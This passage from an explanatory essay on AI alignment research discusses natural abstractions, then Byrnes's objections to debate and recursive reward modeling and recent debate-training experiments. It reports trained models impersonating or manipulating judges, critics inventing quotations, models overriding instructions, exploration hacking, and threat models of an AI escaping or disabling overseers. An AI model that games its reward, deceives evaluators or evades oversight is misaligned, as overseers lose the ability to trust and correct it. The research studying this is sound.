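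Wentworth replied that the universe's local structure strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He argued that it makes no sense to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space, however one describes each patch internally. One of the critics objected that physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which mixes all of them together. Many small local changes of description can also add up to one that involves the whole system. Locality rules out many strange variables, but Wentworth hadn't shown that it leaves only one reasonable choice.

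Their objection about encoding applies to the newer work too. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If one mind stores x and another stores a scrambled version of x produced by such a function, they hold the same information, but nobody can work out x from the scrambled version. The argument above that Λ fixes Γ has the same limitation, since it proves that a translation exists but gives no way to compute it. Wentworth agreed with the objection and said encoding had been his main subject for the past month.

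The theorems also did not explain why minds would divide redundant information into the concepts people use. A gear's speed ω and temperature T are both redundant, but so is any mixture aω + bT. Wentworth's mathematics defined all the redundant information at once and did not single out speed and temperature. He had also once written that small summaries for distant information were basically proven to exist. When Chan and colleagues pointed out that no theorem addressed the size of the summaries, he said he had been overexcited.

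Finally, they worried that Wentworth had run no major experiments, although he regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical and had announced a project to test it almost two years earlier. He replied that he had made simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments to find the right theory rather than to persuade others. Evidence from other researchers was mixed. Image-recognition networks often learn similar features, but networks trained on one kind of algebra problem learned different representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

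### What the later work answers

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, published in December 2023, Wentworth says he wants to understand abstraction and agency well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably, find a good goal among them, and redirect the AI's internal search towards that goal. He thinks interpretability researchers get stuck because they decide in advance that neurons, or directions in the network's activity, are the units that carry concepts. When these units turn out to have several unrelated meanings, he takes this as a sign that people chose them instead of discovering them. He hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in trained systems come to match the natural abstractions in their environment.

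By then he had the concept of natural latents, which apply to finite systems and tolerate approximation. This answers Soares's main technical complaint. A finite number of coin flips is no longer a problem, because the definition allows an error of 0.016, whereas the older theorem required perfect conservation.

Natural latents only partly resolve the complaint about small summaries. If Λ is a natural latent, then an estimate of Λ from one part summarizes nearly all the information that part contains about the other. This works even for the Cauchy distribution. No short summary of 1,000 samples is perfect, but their median locates the centre to within about 0.05 when the curve's scale is 1. However, the redundancy condition requires each part to contain such an estimate. It doesn't explain why so much of the world, including windows, should meet that condition, which was Soares's original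 question.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold but says his main effort has moved to finding the next one. The open problems he lists include encoding and how to find the laws that connect high-level variables. For example, the theory might identify pressure and temperature as the right variables for a gas without giving the gas law that relates them.

He understands minds less well than physical systems. He would like to train different networks on real-world data, see which internal structures they share, and learn from these what the natural abstractions are. This could test Soares's suspicion that each mind's concepts depend on how it was built. The argument against that suspicion is so far mainly intuitive. *Natural Latents* notes that a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between observations, so a system that can pass on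 only a little information should tend to use it. That is a reason to expect trained networks to converge on natural latents, but no theorem yet shows that they do.

Readers of the 2025 update raised versions of Soares's doubt. One argued that concepts such as love and humour, which are among the most important for human values, may be natural only for minds built like human ones. Another doubted that anyone could redirect a mind even after reading its concepts, because its values are probably spread throughout it rather than stored in one place where a new goal could be written. A third replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't hold, so the machinery for planning must be fairly easy to re-aim. The second reader agreed that this works for ten minutes at a time, but argued that someone left alone on an island for fifty years, and altered to work on a single mathematical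 problem, would eventually ask why they were doing it. They would need the same open-ended questioning to solve the problem.

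## Byrnes's objection and the evidence on debate and recursive reward modeling

Byrnes's objection to debate concerns the goals the debaters would have. Even if a judge rewarded the better answer nearly every time, training could still produce a system whose only goal is to win. Most experiments on debate measure how reliably judges reward the better answer, so they test the proponents' hopes more directly than his objection.

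### What a debater would be trying to do

Byrnes raised the objection in a comment on a published discussion from late 2021 between Shah and Yudkowsky. Shah had described one way things might turn out well, in which developers scale up AI and train it with debate, and the systems happen to become good enough to solve alignment, or to set up a stable regime for governing AI, before they become dangerous. Byrnes replied that if the debaters plan how to win, they will probably think of breaking out of their computer and hacking the judge or the opponent. If they don't plan, he argued, they will be too weak to do anything that important.

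Shah didn't see why debaters that weren't trying to win would be weak. He was using "trying to win" in a strong sense, in which a debater would take over the world to win a debate. People don't try to win in that sense, and they are very capable. Byrnes later called his own dilemma a false dichotomy. He still thought a sufficiently capable AI had to be trying to do something, but it could be trying to win while following the spirit of the rules.

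Byrnes replaced the dilemma with a claim about probabilities. In his account, reward makes a mind like or dislike the things that go with it. Many human rewards involve other people, so people care about fitting in, but hardly anyone cares whether the pebbles on a pavement are an even number of centimetres apart. In the simplest form of debate, the AI is rewarded for winning. It would be as indifferent to world takeover in itself as people are to the pebbles, and would want takeover only if it helped it get more of whatever it liked about winning. Byrnes thought it more than 50% likely that takeover would help, and might have put the probability as high as 80% or 90%. He left open whether developers could lower the risk by adding something to debate that shapes the AI's motives directly.

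Shah thought it plausible that his own story had a 50% chance of doom, though he leaned towards 30%. He didn't think the two of them disagreed much.

Another participant illustrated the different senses of "trying" with the example of a televised debate on gun control that has a $1,000 prize. One speaker blurts out an angry reply. Another works out what would persuade a conservative judge. A third realises hijacking the broadcast to advertise a business would pay better than the prize. A fourth ignores the debate because they are building a swarm of machines to harvest the Sun's energy. The last three are looking for ways to get what they want, and differ mainly in how wide a range of options they consider.

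Shah agreed that these cases lie on a continuum, but he thought AIs might become more capable mainly by searching more efficiently among ordinary debating moves, without considering stranger ones. A critic replied that people already reason like the speaker who thinks about the judge, and that this hasn't enabled them to do what Shah's story requires. Shah conceded only that one person reasoning at a human level isn't enough. He presented the story as one that current knowledge doesn't rule out, and said it would be shameful for humanity to run such a risk.

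### Where Byrnes thinks an AI's motives come from

Byrnes's estimate assumed that the AI would learn by model-based reinforcement learning, as he thinks the brain does. He explains why this matters in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Such an AI learns a model of the world and uses it to form plans. A component called the critic scores each plan by its likely reward, and the AI carries out plans that score well. The actual reward then corrects the critic. Byrnes expects future human-level AI to have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by planning with a learned model, than with language models.

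Byrnes thought language models, as of 2025, got nearly all their abilities from imitating human text. In an example with made-up numbers, the chance that a model produces a certain difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% once it has learned to predict text, and 30% after reinforcement learning. Imitation multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and reinforcement learning by another 300. People who behave kindly usually aren't plotting anything, so a model that imitates them probably isn't either. Byrnes expects this protection to weaken as models get more of their abilities from reinforcement learning. A brain-like AI would never have the protection, because it would treat human behaviour as information about the world rather than an example to follow.

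The AI's desires would come from the reward function instead. Suppose developers train a classifier to recognise good and bad behaviour and use its verdicts as the reward. Byrnes argues that this reward can't distinguish between "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught doing bad things", and that a capable AI will end up with the second motive. A debate judge's verdict seems open to the same objection, since a debater can win it by being right or by deceiving the judge.

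Byrnes doesn't think every gap between the critic and the reward is dangerous, because if the AI keeps learning, the reward corrects most mistakes soon after the AI makes them. He sees two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, such as editing one's own reward function or sending a copy of oneself elsewhere, so a correction comes too late. An AI may also deliberately avoid experiences that would change it, as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug.

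Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about solving the problem. He expects AI developers to write the reward function themselves, which would give them more direct control than evolution had over human desires. He also thinks a very capable AI could care about how it acts as well as the results, like someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend. A debater could, for example, want to respect the spirit of the rules, but by his argument, rewarding it for persuading a judge is a poor way to create that desire. In his own research, he is looking for a reward function that would make an AI value kindness and following norms for their own sake. He suspects that the human genome does this with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code.

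### Using AIs to supervise stronger AIs

Byrnes also has three objections to using weaker, trustworthy AIs to supervise stronger ones. They apply most directly to RRM, whose proponents compare its chain of assistants to a proof by induction.

He doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AI trustworthy, so he sees no way to start the chain. He also thinks that supervision could corrupt an assistant that began as trustworthy. The stronger AI's motives may shift as it discovers new options and new ways of seeing the world. The assistant must learn the same things to assess it, so the assistant's motives may shift too. Finally, he doubts that an assistant could assess the stronger AI by checking a small sample of its work. Suppose an AI has spent six months developing a startup's strategy. Each decision depends on what it has learned along the way, so checking 0.1% of its decisions is hardly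 easier than redoing the project.

The sampling objection is weaker against debate if the opponent is a copy of the debater that has learned the same things. The copy could tell the judge which parts of those six months matter. But this helps only if the copy has the goal of exposing the debater, or if the reward reliably makes it do so.

### Whether a critic helps the judge

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. Debate often helped when the debaters could read a passage the judge couldn't see, which suggests some of the benefit came from quoting evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this advantage by showing the judge both the problem and the proposed answer.

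They tested five pairs of language models on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. Consultancy, the usual comparison, had no critic. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's score for identifying correct answers and its score for identifying incorrect ones. This penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70% of answers are correct, such a judge is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.41 because it never identifies an incorrect answer.

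| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge checks the answer itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

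The last column covers a reviewed set of correct verdicts. In the pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Where debate worked, the critic was clearly better, and the judge checked its claims and approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving wrong answers is especially harmful in training because it rewards the AI for bad work.

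Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the size of one gain depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairs that benefited, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. The theoretical case for debate relies on long exchanges letting a weak judge settle questions far beyond its own ability. These results give no evidence for that. They support RRM about as much as they support debate, since a proposal, one criticism and a verdict are also the simplest form of assisted evaluation.

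Elasky and colleagues cite similar evidence from human judges. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models became better critics, but their own outputs became harder to criticise. RRM depends on critics improving fast enough to keep up with that added difficulty.

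### What happens when debaters train against a judge

Better labels don't guarantee a better model, because an AI in training can learn to exploit whatever mistakes the judge still makes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model acts as the judge and supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They didn't use the correct answers in training, but they knew them and could see when the judge was fooled.

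In the debate version, one copy of the model, Alice, solved the problem and another, Bob, criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times. If Alice won six votes, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The rewards from both roles were used to train the same model. In the comparison version, Alice had no opponent.

Without an opponent, Alice soon learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

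With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

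This success depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticisms. Without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited Bob to 150 words, which also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Longer exchanges did help when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Letting Alice reply to Bob then made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate. But the debates weren't honest. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice answered in capital letters.

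Another group trained smaller open models on easier mathematics problems and found a sharper version of this conflict. With a weak judge, the solver's accuracy rose more in debate than in consultancy. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The group reported one run of each version, so the comparison is tentative, but the results show that debate can improve answers while teaching one debater to mislead.

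Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing motives when they told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and sometimes failed to hide that she meant to mislead the judge. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy reached roughly its usual peak. But training also taught Bob to ignore his standard instruction to confirm correct solutions, because attacking those solutions earned him more reward. In both cases the reward overrode the prompt, as one would expect from Byrnes's account. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that an instruction is much easier to override than a learned goal. And these debaters had no realistic opportunity to break out, so their good behaviour doesn't show what a more capable planner would do with one.

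The study also bears on RRM, where developers train an assistant first and then use it to help judge a more capable agent. In preliminary trials, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice did no better than no critic. Evidence on fixed critics is not settled, since Kenton and colleagues also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that critics improved accuracy but that optimising them against the solver added little. In two further trials, the researchers used the correct answers to set Bob's reward. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. An RRM assistant would need both skills. None of these experiments built a chain in which each assistant helps to train the next, so they don't test the claim that errors stay small from one step to another.

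### Arguments that nobody can check

Even an honest critic may fail to find a flaw. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones. At least one of these is false, but neither side can work out which. For instance, a debater might make simple arithmetic depend on claims about enormous prime numbers. If an honest opponent loses whenever they can't name the mistake, debaters have an incentive to be dishonest.

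Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the one whose probability it judges to be furthest off, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator only has to give sensible probabilities, not find the flaw. Under certain assumptions, honesty is the prover's best strategy.

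Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. They mainly used a model with 1 billion parameters, but also tried 3 billion and 8 billion. A more capable model checked the final claims. The estimator was trained on its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). Its score fluctuated without steadily improving, its accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities in a sample debate were close to 50%. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim.

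Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn. They also list the experiment's small scale as a likely cause, and their evidence is too weak to separate the two. They updated the prover only once every five rounds, so it got about 20 updates in a run of 100 rounds, and it barely changed from the starting model. Because the models never learned to play well, the experiment doesn't show whether good play would be honest.

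### What else debate's proponents think must hold

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. The group, from the UK AI Security Institute, includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented the method. Their example is a somewhat superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

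Their argument has four steps:

1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An AI that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The experiments on judges are mainly relevant to the second step. That step also requires a solution to obfuscated arguments and human judgements without serious systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues consider good human judgement one of the hardest requirements, and they exclude questions about values from their example.

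For the first step, developers must rule out exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids certain winning moves so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. This is close to Byrnes's example of refusing an addictive drug. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to guarantee that an AI has explored enough, and call this a major gap. They would rather work on this problem than look for scheming directly, because whether an AI is passing up reward is better defined than what its goals are.

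But full exploration is safe only if honest answers get the highest reward. If a debater could get more by hacking the judge, encouraging the debater to look for every high-reward strategy would make Byrnes's problem worse. The safety case therefore also depends on the isolated data centre and on the AI not being extremely superhuman.

The last two steps rely on being able to correct mistakes in time. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the delay before the next round of training, and T the number of decisions. With a perfect reward signal, the AI's total loss compared with an aligned system can be kept on the order of ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then on the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks as training corrects the AI over more decisions.

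This works only while ρ is small. If a single decision could let the AI escape or disable its overseers, ρ would be enormous and the AI might never return for the next round of training. Buhl and colleagues accepted that in such high-stakes settings developers would need separate assurance that the AI isn't merely pretending to be aligned. They didn't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines, even for the low-stakes case.
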